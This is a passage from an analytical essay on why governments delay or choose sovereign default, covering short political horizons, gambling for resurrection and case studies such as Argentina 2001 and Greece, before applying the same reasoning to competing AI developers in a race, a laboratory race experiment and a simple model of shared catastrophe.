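Owning bonds gives a group a reason to oppose default, but not always the power to prevent it. Lebanon's banks wanted their government to pay in March 2020, and it defaulted anyway. A government that pays to protect its banks may also be helping people who own no bonds, since defaults often come with banking crises that hurt them too. To show that repayment was dominated, an analyst would have to show that another way of protecting the banks, perhaps giving them new capital after a default, would have cost the country less.

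Repaying debt can do great harm, as it did in Romania in the 1980s. The country's communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, set out to clear a foreign debt of roughly $10 billion. His government exported food and fuel while it rationed bread and cut heating and electricity at home. Romania had paid off nearly all of the debt by the spring of 1989, and a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu that December.

The hardship alone does not prove that repayment was dominated, because default would have caused harm too. But Romania could have repaid more slowly, which would very probably have been better for Romanians. It had already rescheduled some of its debt early in the decade, and Poland kept rescheduling its own throughout the 1980s and later had about half of what it owed to other governments written off.

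Uneven hardship explains part of Ceaușescu's choice, since senior party officials had their own shops and escaped the worst shortages. He also seems to have valued independence from foreign creditors for its own sake. The case does not fit Ballard-Rosa's theory well, because an urbanizing autocracy took food from its cities to pay foreigners. Perhaps Ceaușescu feared urban revolt less because he trusted his security forces to contain it, as they did when workers rioted in Brașov in 1987.

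### Short horizons

Even a leader who bears a fair share of the costs may not expect to bear them for long. Suppose a default would bring relief worth 8 this year and cost 10 next year, and the leader's discount factor is 0.95. A leader who is certain to stay in office values next year's cost at 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, which is more than 8, and so repays. A leader who has a 70 per cent chance of staying, and cares nothing about what happens after leaving, values it at 0.95 × 0.7 × 10, or 6.65, and so defaults. The chance of losing office has lowered the effective discount factor, the weight the leader gives to next year's costs, from 0.95 to 0.665. With these figures, any such leader whose chance of staying is below 84 per cent will default.

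Most leaders presumably care a little about what happens to their country, party or reputation after they leave. If the leader with a 70 per cent chance of staying gave costs after leaving office about half the weight of costs while in office, repaying would barely be the better choice.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2017), in *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk*, build this idea into the standard model. In their model, the leader diverts some public money to private use, so public spending is worth more to a politician in office than to one out of it. For Mexico, they estimate that a politician who loses office gets 16 per cent of the well-being that the same spending would bring in office. Elections come every four years on average, and a leader with an even chance of winning each one has an effective discount factor of about 0.86 a year, compared with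 0.95 for citizens.

The standard model of sovereign default can match real debts and spreads only if governments are extremely impatient. Fitting it to Mexico requires a discount rate of 17.4 per cent a year. When Chatterjee and Eyigungor add elections, a rate of 5.1 per cent is enough, because the leader's fear of losing office accounts for the rest of the impatience.

In the next version of the model, the leader's chances of staying in office depend on the economy. Voters infer from recent growth whether the leader's policies are working, so a run of bad years makes defeat more likely. The leader then cares less about the future and becomes more willing to risk default in order to borrow now, so lenders charge higher interest.

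| Version of the model, fitted to Mexico | Standard deviation of the spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model without elections | 0.33 |
| Elections that the leader always has an even chance of winning | 0.33 |
| The same, with long spells of good and bad growth | 0.66 |
| Chance of winning depends on growth | 1.70 |
| Actual data | 2.50 |

Chatterjee and Eyigungor chose the value of office to match Mexico's average spread, so the match to that average is no evidence for the theory. The table's improvement in matching how much the spread varies is more impressive, because they did not choose the value to fit that. Turkey shows a similar gain. For Peru, however, the spread varies too much in the full model, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 1.96 in the data. The two economists attribute this to the lack of spread data from Peru's turbulent 1980s.

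### When a short horizon delays default

A leader who may soon leave office will borrow more, but will not necessarily default sooner. The timing of default depends on whether its costs come before or after its benefits. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model, the country loses output and access to credit straight away, and only later benefits from keeping the income it no longer owes to creditors.

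In the reverse of the earlier example, default costs 8 this year and saves 10 next year. The country should default, and a secure leader will, because the saving is worth 9.5 today, more than the cost of 8. The leader with a 70 per cent chance of staying values the saving at only 6.65 and keeps paying. Chatterjee and Eyigungor suggest that this could explain why unpopular leaders often put off a default and why a change of leader often brings one on. In their simulations, the frequency of elections falls in the years before a default and jumps in the quarter when it happens, which suggests that a new leader has often just arrived.

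To tell whether a leader's insecure hold on office makes default more likely, a forecaster needs to know whether defaulting or repaying would hurt sooner. The order is often clearer in AI development, where delaying a release costs a company revenue at once, while the harm the delay may prevent lies in the future. Executives who expected to leave soon would therefore have less reason to wait.

### Why a change of government can trigger a default

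*Heterogeneous Borrowers in Quantitative Models of Sovereign Default* (Hatchondo, Martinez and Sapriza, 2007) models patient and impatient governments that alternate in power, with lenders who know which kind is in office. Both kinds repay small debts and default on very large ones, but there is a range in between where a patient government repays and an impatient one defaults. If a patient government has borrowed that much and an impatient one replaces it, the new government defaults even though the economy has not changed, which Hatchondo and colleagues call a political default.

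Such defaults were less common where governments changed more often, at least over the range they studied, which is the opposite of what one might expect. When the chance of a change was 1.5 per cent a quarter, so that each kind of government lasted about 16 years on average, 96 per cent of changes from a patient government to an impatient one triggered a default. When the chance was 2.5 per cent, so that each kind lasted about 10 years, 4 per cent did.

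The reason is the price lenders charge beforehand. Suppose that if a patient government promises to repay 10 next quarter, any successor would honour the promise, but if it promises 12, an impatient successor would default. Suppose also that the safe interest rate is zero and that defaulting would cost the country 12, the same as repaying.

| Chance of an impatient successor next quarter | Money raised by promising 10 | Money raised by promising 12 | Extra money raised |
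|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 10 | 11.82 | 1.82 |
| 2.5 per cent | 10 | 11.70 | 1.70 |

Promising to repay 12 next quarter instead of 10 costs the country an extra 2 when the debt falls due. The patient government in Hatchondo and colleagues' model has a quarterly discount factor of 0.9, so it values that cost at 1.80 today. In the more stable country, the larger promise raises an extra 1.82, so the government borrows the larger sum. In the less stable country, it raises only an extra 1.70, so the government stops at 10. Lenders mark down the whole issue for the risk of default, so a small rise in that risk makes the last part of the loan much more expensive. When the impatient government eventually takes office in the less stable country, it inherits a debt that even an impatient government is willing to repay.

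A political default also requires earlier bad luck, because even in the stable country a patient government borrows that heavily only after a run of poor years. The effect of stability reverses once politics is stable enough for patient governments to borrow in the dangerous range. Beyond that point, more stability makes default less likely, because an impatient successor is less likely to take office.

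Alternating between patient and impatient governments itself raises borrowing costs. Hatchondo and colleagues' simulated country pays an average spread of 6.3 per cent if the two alternate and politics is fairly stable, compared with 0.3 per cent if all governments are patient and 1.5 per cent if all are impatient. A country whose governments are all impatient can therefore default less often than one whose governments are sometimes patient, because lenders never let it build up as much debt.

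The exact figures deserve little weight. The economists assumed a large gap in patience between the two kinds of government instead of estimating it from real ones. The governments in their model also borrow for only one quarter at a time, so lenders can reprice the entire debt whenever politics changes. Real governments sell bonds that last for years, and investors who bought them under a trusted president can't demand a higher rate when a less trusted candidate moves ahead in the polls. The more useful lesson is that what a new government does depends on how much the old one borrowed, which depends partly on whether lenders expected the new one.

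### Parties that want different things

Governments can also disagree about default when they are equally patient. *The Dynamics of Sovereign Default Risk and Political Turnover* (Scholl, 2015) models two parties that discount the future at the same rate but want different amounts of public spending. The party that wants more spending has to set higher taxes, which discourage work, and it finds debt payments harder to bear. It therefore defaults more readily, and lenders charge it higher interest rates.

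Voters take those borrowing costs into account, which gives the low-spending party a reason to borrow more. When debt is moderate, each extra loan makes that party's rival look riskier to lenders and so less attractive to voters.

Scholl fitted the model to Argentina and simulated 10,000 years. Most defaults followed a severe fall in productivity. Purely political defaults, which happened without any such fall, were rare. They occurred in 4 to 9 per cent of the cases in which the high-spending party took over from the low-spending one.

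Governments can also lose power through protest. *Tax Revolts and Sovereign Defaults* (Arce, Morgan and Werquin, 2025) models households that can revolt against a government's taxes and spending. A revolt lowers output and makes the ruling party less likely to stay in office. The two parties are again equally patient and differ only in how much they want to redistribute income.

Revolts have opposing effects on default in this model. They make it more likely that a left-wing party will replace a right-wing one, and left-wing parties are more prone to default when they take office. But people also revolt more often against governments that default, which deters default. Arce and colleagues find that the two effects roughly cancel out, so revolts barely change how often the country defaults. Revolts do increase the country's debt. Lenders offer better terms because they know that revolts deter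 default, and governments of both parties then borrow more.

Arce and colleagues think this describes Argentina under Mauricio Macri, the right-wing president from 2015 to 2019. Macri faced frequent protests and ran large deficits, and the country defaulted soon after the left returned to power. Across 426 political crises in countries with credit ratings below A−, they also found that spreads rose by about 0.2 percentage points on average. This rise is small, and it does not show whether the crises or the financial trouble came first, since a government in financial trouble tends to cut spending or raise taxes, and both provoke protests.

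### Argentina in 2001

Argentina's default of December 2001 looks at first like a clear case of political default. Carlos Menem, whom foreign investors generally trusted, was president for ten years, and his government borrowed heavily. A long recession began in 1998. Menem's successor, Fernando de la Rúa, tried to keep up debt payments through severe austerity, including a 13 per cent cut to public-sector wages and many pensions in July 2001. Scholl recounts that his opponents, meanwhile, campaigned for higher public spending. De la Rúa resigned on 20 December amid deadly protests. Congress chose Adolfo Rodríguez Saá as interim president, and he announced the default on 23 December.

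The conditions that Hatchondo and colleagues describe are long tenure, heavy borrowing, a run of bad years and then a change of government. Austerity also fell unevenly. It hit public employees and pensioners hard, so a government that answered to them had more reason to stop paying the debt than one that hoped to keep investors' confidence.

The sequence of events fits the theory less well. In November, while de la Rúa was still president, the ratings agency Standard & Poor's declared Argentina in selective default because it considered a debt exchange forced. At the start of December the government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts, and within days the International Monetary Fund withheld a loan payment. With no lenders left, almost any president would probably have defaulted within months. The change of government may have affected only the date of the default and who announced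 it.

The short-horizon theory better explains the delay. De la Rúa's government was unpopular and would have taken the immediate blame for a default, while the savings would have gone mainly to a later president. Rodríguez Saá's position was even weaker, since he was meant to serve only until elections in March, and he resigned after a week. If default had still threatened serious immediate harm, he would have had a strong reason to leave it to a successor. But by late December the economy was near its lowest point and the banking system was already in crisis. Much of the harm had been done, so default brought mostly relief, and members of Congress cheered when he announced it.

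This reading explains the behaviour of both presidents without assuming that either misunderstood the situation. But a short horizon can explain either payment or default if an analyst decides after the event whether the costs came first. To test the theory, the analyst would have to estimate the order of costs before knowing what the government did.

### Ecuador in 2008

Ecuador is a better test of political explanations because its government could easily have paid. Rafael Correa had talked of restructuring the debt before he took office in January 2007. Hatchondo and colleagues mention that investors responded by selling Ecuador's bonds. Correa's government declared the default in December 2008.

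A short time horizon does not explain Correa's decision to default in 2008 well. He faced an election in April 2009, but he was popular, and voters had approved his new constitution by a wide margin in September 2008. He therefore had good reason to expect that he would face the later consequences of the default himself. He won the election in the first round and remained president until 2017, so he was still in office when Ecuador began selling bonds again in 2014, at high interest rates. If he gave the later consequences little weight in 2008, fear of losing office is not the most likely reason.

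The default also didn't happen as Hatchondo and colleagues' model would suggest. In that model, an impatient government defaults as soon as it takes office, but Correa's government kept paying for nearly two years. The model also implies that political defaults are rare where politics is unstable, because lenders keep debts low. Ecuador had been highly unstable, with three elected presidents forced out between 1997 and 2005, and Correa defaulted even though its debt was low.

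The uneven distribution of losses explains more. Bondholders took most of the immediate losses, and many of them were abroad, where their losses do not count in a cost-benefit analysis for Ecuador. The later cost was spread across taxpayers and firms that needed foreign credit, few of whom could have traced their losses to the default. Correa's poorer supporters could see the public spending much more easily than the higher interest rates of the following decade.

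Correa's convictions probably mattered as well. He regarded much of the debt as illegitimate, and in 2007 he set up a commission to audit it. But the timing of the default suggests a financial motive. His government waited until oil prices had collapsed in the second half of 2008, which made the savings from default more attractive than they had been during his first year.

### Do new governments default early?

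If some governments are more willing to default than others, defaults in good times should cluster near the start of a leader's time in power. In the usual version of the theory, a "good" government defaults only in bad times, while a "bad" one defaults whatever the state of the economy. A bad government therefore has no reason to wait and should default soon after taking office.

The record of elected leaders does not show this. In 36 countries between 1975 and 2005, elected leaders took their governments into default 57 times. In 45 of those cases, the government was not already in default on other debt. The table groups these 45 new defaults by the quarter of the leader's expected term in which they happened. Good times are years in which economic growth was above trend.

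| Part of the leader's term | New defaults in good times | New defaults in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5 | 9 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 9 |
| Third quarter | 5 | 5 |
| Last quarter | 5 | 4 |

Defaults in good times are spread almost evenly across the term. Those in bad times lean towards the first half, but a good government that inherited a problem would also default early. Some leaders also resign or die before their terms end, which leaves fewer late quarters in which a default could happen. Among first-term leaders, 8 per cent of those who served in the first quarter of a term started a new default in it, compared with 7 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in each of the last two. Defaults in good times also show no sign of clustering early when good times are measured by the country's debts or reserves.

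This is strong evidence against the crude version of the theory but weaker evidence against the more careful ones. In Hatchondo and colleagues' model, an impatient government defaults on arrival only if its predecessor borrowed heavily after a run of bad years, so most new governments would have no reason to default at once. The count also leaves out leaders who took over when an elected president resigned, as Rodríguez Saá did, and turnover may matter most in the middle of a crisis. A new finance minister can also change policy under the same president. With only 18 new defaults in good times, a moderate tendency to default early could easily go unnoticed.

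Default may not ruin a leader's chances of re-election. In the same records, elected leaders who defaulted were, if anything, slightly more likely to win re-election than those who did not, particularly when they defaulted early in a term. There are too few cases to establish cause, and the leaders' parties had no similar advantage. The Dominican Republic illustrates how defaulting early might help a leader. Leonel Fernández became president in August 2004, after a banking crisis had doubled the public debt. He restructured the country's bonds the following April, and the economy recovered. Voters, who could reasonably conclude that he had dealt with a problem someone else had created, re-elected him in 2008.

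A leader who had run up the debt would have found that argument harder to make. Voters might take a default as proof of earlier mistakes. A leader unsure whether to default would also find it safer to keep paying, since default is seldom the right choice and a wrong one would be hard to hide. A leader responsible for the debt may therefore keep paying well after a newcomer would have stopped.

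## Taking larger risks when already losing

A leader about to lose office has little reason to fear a worse outcome, because the people who would punish a disaster will remove the leader anyway. Suppose a leader stays in office only if the country's outcome is at least 0. A safe policy gives −2 for certain, while a gamble gives +1 with a 20 per cent chance and −10 otherwise.

| Choice | Good luck (20 per cent) | Bad luck (80 per cent) | Average | Leader's chance of survival |
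|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gamble | +1 | −10 | −7.8 | 20 per cent |
| Worse gamble | +0.5 | −12 | −9.5 | 20 per cent |

The gamble is much worse on average than the safe policy, but the safe policy gives the leader no chance of staying in office. A leader who cared only about office would therefore gamble. A leader who also cared about the country would weigh a 20 per cent chance of staying in office against an extra expected loss of 5.8, and would gamble only if staying in office were worth more than 29 on the same scale.

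This motive can lead a leader to choose a gamble that is worse on average, but it gives no reason to prefer one that is worse in every state. The worse gamble can reach 0 only when the ordinary gamble does too, so it cannot improve the leader's chances. A leader who cared only about office would be indifferent between the two, and one who cared even slightly about the country would choose the ordinary gamble. The same reasoning applies to stochastically dominated options, which are never more likely than the alternative to reach any given level, including 0. A leader who prefers an option that is worse whatever happens must be mistaken or want something the analyst has left out.

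The leader no longer wants to take risks once they are safe. If the safe policy gave +2, the same leader would refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −1, even though the gamble averages 8.9.

### Gambling for resurrection

Few real leaders face such a sharp threshold, but a gradual one has a similar effect. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model a leader who needs the support of more than half of a group, each of whom is more likely to stay loyal if a war or dispute ends well. Suppose the group has 200 members, and each stays loyal with a probability equal to the outcome, which runs from 0 to 1. By their approximation, the leader survives 8 per cent of the time if the outcome is 0.4, 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and 92 per cent if it is 0.6.

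A leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 can raise the chance of survival from 8 to 25 per cent by taking a 50-50 bet between 0.3 and 0.5. A leader heading for 0.6 who takes a 50-50 bet between 0.5 and 0.7 lowers the chance of survival from 92 to 75 per cent. Neither bet changes the average outcome, and neither leader likes risk for its own sake.

Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916 its leaders badly needed a peace they could present as sufficient at home. They turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. It did in April 1917, and by November 1918 Germany had lost and the Kaiser had abdicated. But the German naval staff had predicted that submarines would force Britain to make peace within months, before American troops could make much difference. Leaders who believed that forecast could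 have thought the gamble was good for Germany as well as for themselves.

This behaviour is usually called gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studies it in foreign interventions, where a head of state knows much more than the public. Voters who can't tell a bad decision from bad luck may judge leaders by results, which gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to fight on. In Goemans and Fey's model, leaders have an incentive to gamble even though nobody hides anything, because supporters cannot promise in advance to keep a leader who fails. Telling supporters more would therefore not remove the incentive.

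### Gambling for redemption

A government can also take growing risks for the sake of its citizens. *Gambling for Redemption and Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Conesa and Kehoe, 2015) models a government that cares only about its citizens' well-being and faces no risk of losing office. A recession has cut its tax revenue, and nobody knows when the economy will recover.

Cutting public spending hurts more in a recession than in normal times, so this government wants to borrow now and bear the cost after the recovery. But a larger debt exposes it to a panic, in which lenders who fear a default cause one by refusing to buy new bonds. It can escape this danger by paying its debt down to a level at which it would repay even in a panic. If it wants to protect spending more than it wants to escape the danger, it borrows more in the hope of a recovery, which Conesa and Kehoe call gambling for redemption.

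In the main example, a recession cuts GDP by 10 per cent and has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year. The chance of a panic is 4 per cent a year, default permanently destroys 5 per cent of output, and a sixth of the debt falls due each year. In normal times, the government is safe from panic if its debt is below about 66 per cent of GDP, and it defaults even without a panic if its debt is above about 126 per cent. The recession lowers both limits.

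| Debt when the recession begins (per cent of normal GDP) | What the government does while the recession lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 44 | Borrows until debt reaches 44, the new safe limit |
| Slightly above 44 | Pays debt down to escape the risk of panic |
| Higher, but below 66 | Borrows until debt reaches 66, then waits |
| Above 66 but still sustainable | Mostly holds debt steady and waits |
| Above the new upper limit | Defaults at once |

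Gambling is fairly limited here, but a deeper recession makes it much more common. If GDP falls by 20 per cent, the safe limit drops to 23 per cent of normal GDP and the upper limit to 93 per cent, and governments with almost any sustainable level of debt borrow more. A better chance of recovery or a lower chance of panic also encourages borrowing. Short-term debt discourages it, because the government has to find new lenders for more of its debt each year. In the milder recession, no government gambles if all its bonds fall due within a year.

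*Chronic Sovereign Debt Crises in the Eurozone, 2010–2012* (Arellano, Conesa and Kehoe, 2012) adds that low interest rates and a low cost of default encourage governments to gamble on a recovery, while high interest rates and a high cost of default encourage them to pay down debt. If the cost of default is low enough and the recession drags on, the government eventually borrows so much that only a recovery the next year can prevent default.

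The government in this model is not taking an economically dominated risk, because it has chosen what is best for its citizens on average. Some of these gambles will end badly, so a default after years of heavy borrowing does not prove that the borrowing was a mistake or that ministers were protecting their jobs. An analyst has to ask whether the odds at the time justified the government's decision to wait.

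### The euro-area crisis

Between 2010 and 2013, the governments of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain kept adding to their debts even though high spreads indicated a risk of crisis. An earlier model by Harold Cole and Kehoe had implied that they should pay their debts down. Conesa and Kehoe argue that the governments kept borrowing because the recession was so deep. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff instead think that governments and lenders in such episodes fool themselves into believing that "this time is different".

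Lenders almost certainly understood the risk of a Greek default by the end of 2011, when Greek bonds yielded about 36 per cent. Arellano and her co-authors calculate that investors would demand this yield if they saw an even chance of a default that would cost them half their money. Lenders are more likely to have misjudged the risk before 2008, when they lent to Greece at almost the same rate as to Germany.

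Greece is the closest example of a gamble that failed. In October 2009 a new government under George Papandreou revealed that the budget deficit was much larger than its predecessor had reported. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent Greece €110 billion in May 2010, but private bondholders did not take losses until March 2012. By then the losses came to about 75 per cent of the bonds' value, and Papandreou had been out of office for four months.

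It is less clear who was gambling. The IMF's 2013 review of the loan concluded that restructuring at the start would have been better for Greece but that its euro-area partners would not accept it. Banks in those countries held Greek bonds, and the delay gave them time to reduce their holdings. Arellano and colleagues suggest that Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of Germany and France, may have been gambling for the redemption of the euro. A Greek leader who did not fear losing office might therefore have waited just as long to restructure.

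Arellano and colleagues also argue that the rescuers encouraged governments to gamble. Rescue loans were cheaper than market loans, and the European Central Bank held down interest rates by buying the bonds of troubled countries. The plan of July 2011 for a "voluntary" loss on Greek bonds suggested to other governments that default might not cost them much. But the rescue loans came with demands for spending cuts, which discourage gambling. The argument is based on the model, not on a comparison with similar countries that received no help. By 2012, public institutions had largely replaced private lenders, so Conesa and Kehoe apply their theory only to the period before the rescues.

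The model's figures are also too uncertain to identify which governments had borrowed too much. Arellano and colleagues cite an earlier version in which a government was safe from panic up to a debt of about 120 per cent of GDP and could sustain about 210 per cent. In the later version, those limits are 66 and 126 per cent. A government with a debt of 120 per cent would be just safe from panic in the earlier version, but close to the level at which default is certain in the later one.

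Ireland, Portugal and Spain avoided defaulting on their bonds, helped by the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to do whatever it took to save the euro. If their borrowing was a gamble, it succeeded. A researcher who collects only cases of delayed default will miss successes like these and overestimate how foolish it is to wait.

### Why governments delay default

Borensztein and Panizza describe three ways that delaying a default can make it worse. Spending cuts that nobody expects to succeed shrink the economy without restoring confidence. Prolonged uncertainty keeps interest rates high, which hurts investment and banks. A government may also press banks to buy more of its bonds, which later collapse in value. They note that in Argentina, even Wall Street bankers reportedly had to work hard to persuade officials to begin restructuring.

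They use a simple model to show when a government should wait. Let D₀ be the cost to the country of defaulting now, D₁ the larger cost of defaulting later, and Π the chance that emergency measures avert default altogether. Waiting is better for the country only if

Π > (D₁ − D₀)/D₁

If default costs 6 now and 10 later, waiting lowers the expected cost only if the measures have a better than 40 per cent chance of success. If the chance is only 20 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 8, so the country should default now.

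Now suppose that any default gives the responsible minister a 50 per cent chance of losing office. Waiting raises the minister's chance of staying from 50 to 60 per cent, because there is a 20 per cent chance of avoiding default and, if that fails, an even chance of keeping the job anyway. The minister gains 10 percentage points of job security, while the country loses 2. A minister who cared only about the job would wait however small the chance of avoiding default.

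This is gambling for resurrection, but it is hard to distinguish from a more respectable reason for delay that Borensztein and Panizza also consider. Lenders may be more forgiving of an unavoidable default, so a government may wait until everyone agrees it has no alternative, accepting more economic damage now for better borrowing terms later.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A government trying to convince lenders should want outsiders to inspect its accounts, and should need less time to convince them when the cause of its trouble is obvious, as after an earthquake. A minister gambling to keep the job has reason to hide bad news, and should become more willing to default once the job is either secure or certain to be lost. Borensztein and Panizza do not test these predictions, and they describe the timing of default as relatively unexplored.

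### Do defaults cost leaders their jobs?

Borensztein and Panizza looked at democracies that defaulted between 1980 and 2003 and found election results from before and after the default for 19 of them. The ruling coalition lost votes in all of these countries except Ukraine, and the average fall was 16 percentage points.

Voters may have been punishing the recession that came with default rather than the default itself. The euro-area crisis offers a rough comparison. Papandreou's party fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012, after Greece restructured its debt. Ruling parties also lost votes in 2011 in Ireland and Spain, where neither government had defaulted on its bonds. Ireland's Fianna Fáil fell from 42 per cent to 17 per cent, and Spain's Socialists fell from 44 per cent to 29 per cent.

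Finance ministers seem more likely to lose their jobs after a default. Borensztein and Panizza tracked the official who represents each country at the IMF, usually the finance minister and sometimes the head of the central bank. The chance that this official was replaced was 19 per cent in calm years and 26 per cent after a default. Defaults on bank loans made no clear difference, but after defaults on bonds the chance was over 40 per cent. Within 18 months of a bond default, more than 90 per cent of these officials had been replaced, compared with 47 per cent over a similar period in calm times. The figures for bond defaults rest on few cases, since there were only 20 worldwide between 1981 and 2004.

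The evidence for presidents and prime ministers is weaker. The chief executive changed in the year of the default or the year after in 11 of 22 defaults. Borensztein and Panizza call this more than twice the normal rate, but their normal rate, about 20 per cent, covers only one year. At that rate, 36 per cent of leaders would leave office within two years, or about 8 out of 22. The excess of three could easily be due to chance.

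Economists can also infer the political cost from how much governments borrow. *Political Cost of Default and Business Cycle in Emerging Countries* (Prosperi, 2016) adds to Arellano's model a leader who is more likely to lose power after defaulting. The model then produces realistic levels of debt and spreads, which such models usually fail to do together. Prosperi finds the estimated political cost consistent with the fall in confidence in Argentina's government around its 2001 default. This gives the idea some support, but confidence would have fallen in such a deep recession anyway.

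A finance minister may have more reason to delay a default than the president. Borensztein and Panizza found that economic officials were more likely to lose their jobs after a default in dictatorships than in democracies, perhaps because a dictator can more easily blame the minister and stay on. Forecasters should find out who controls the timing of a default and whether that person could stay in office by dismissing someone else.

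### Falling behind in an AI race

An AI developer that has fallen behind may be in a similar position. If it needs a competitive model to raise its next round of funding, a cautious release schedule may guarantee failure, while a rushed one leaves some chance of success. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Its executives may also believe they would handle powerful AI more responsibly than the leading company. They would then see catching up as a risk worth taking for everyone's sake, much as the government does in Conesa and Kehoe's model.

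Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a game in pairs, each playing as a company racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

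In each round, players earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a further 100 points, worth £2, or 50 if the players tied. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

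| Maximum risk of setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 per cent | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90 per cent | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

The table shows a player's expected points. In the two riskier versions, both players do far better if both stay safe, but a player whose rival is always unsafe does better by being unsafe too. Playing unsafe only occasionally is even more tempting. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, that move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

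Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six bets, to predict unsafe play.

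They added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64 per cent. But South Africans made up 69 per cent of its players, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant.

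The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weak, and it comes from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. Four of the six models in their main analysis include a player's position in the race, and position has a statistically significant effect of its own in only one of them. In that model, each extra step ahead lowers the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players chose safe in the previous round. If the player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimated odds rise with each step ahead. In the two simpler models, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant.

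An effect confined to rounds that follow mutual safety would make some sense. A player can catch up only while the rival is playing safe, because two unsafe players advance at the same speed. But even a player who is sure to lose should always play unsafe, because unsafe moves earn more points in every round and only winners can suffer a setback. The experiment cannot distinguish playing unsafe for this reason from playing unsafe in a desperate attempt to win.

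The rival's last move is a better predictor. In the main analysis, an unsafe move by the rival roughly doubled the odds of a player choosing unsafe in the next round. The effect was smaller, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the preregistered type of model. That model accounts for some pairs being generally less safe than others, so part of the apparent copying may come from two players who had both settled into unsafe play. If people do match their rivals, that matters more for AI developers than a fear of falling behind would, because one reckless company could make even a comfortable leader less careful.

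### Private setbacks and shared disasters

A setback in this game affects only a winner who has taken risks, and it costs them a few pounds at most. Players can avoid it by always playing safe or by losing, whatever their rival does. In a model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90 per cent is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this keeps the player half a step behind for the rest of the game, so only the rival can suffer a setback.

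A shared catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever caused it, so being careful or coming second would not protect a developer from a rival's accident. A lagging developer might take more risks because other people would bear most of the harm, and because a reckless leader had already put it in danger. It could also hold back, since catching up would add to a danger it shared, and winning would be worth little after a disaster.

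An experiment could test this by letting one player's unsafe moves raise the chance that both players lose everything. It would also need some people to play without a rival. Everyone in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so we can't tell from their results how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher pay for unsafe moves.

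## Racing when every competitor shares the catastrophe

A government that pays its debts escapes most of the damage when another government defaults. Lenders may charge similar borrowers more for a while, but the banking crisis and lost output fall mainly on the country that defaulted. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would also harm the careful ones, so how much a developer gains from restraint depends on what its rivals do. Models of default can usually leave out this dependence.

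*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Economists have since disagreed about whether a bigger potential disaster would make competitors more careful.

To see why, suppose two developers each have a system ready, and deploying either system carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each developer loses D. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 if its system is safe, and the other then has no reason to deploy. The first developer's expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D, or 80 − 0.2D. A developer that waits while its rival deploys has an expected payoff of −0.2D, because it wins nothing and still suffers any disaster.

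| Loss from a disaster (D) | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −120 | −200 | 0 |

If the rival will deploy anyway, going first is better by 80 in every row, because the developer faces the same danger whether or not it goes first. If the rival would wait, deploying is better only when 0.2D is less than 80, so D must be below 400.

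Developers are seldom certain what a rival will do. Suppose a developer thinks that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability q. The developer then does better to deploy whenever D is below 400/(1 − q). That limit is 800 if q is 50 per cent and 4,000 if q is 90 per cent. When D is 1,000, the developer deploys if q is above 60 per cent. A forecaster may therefore learn more from a developer's beliefs about its rivals than from its beliefs about the danger.

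It is also harder to say whether such a risk is economically dominated. When D is 1,000, a developer that deploys first expects to lose 120. Both developers would do better if neither deployed, so deployment is dominated for the two together, and for anyone else a disaster would harm. But one developer can't bring about that outcome alone. If its rival is determined to deploy, it expects to lose 200 unless it deploys first.

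### When the size of the disaster drops out

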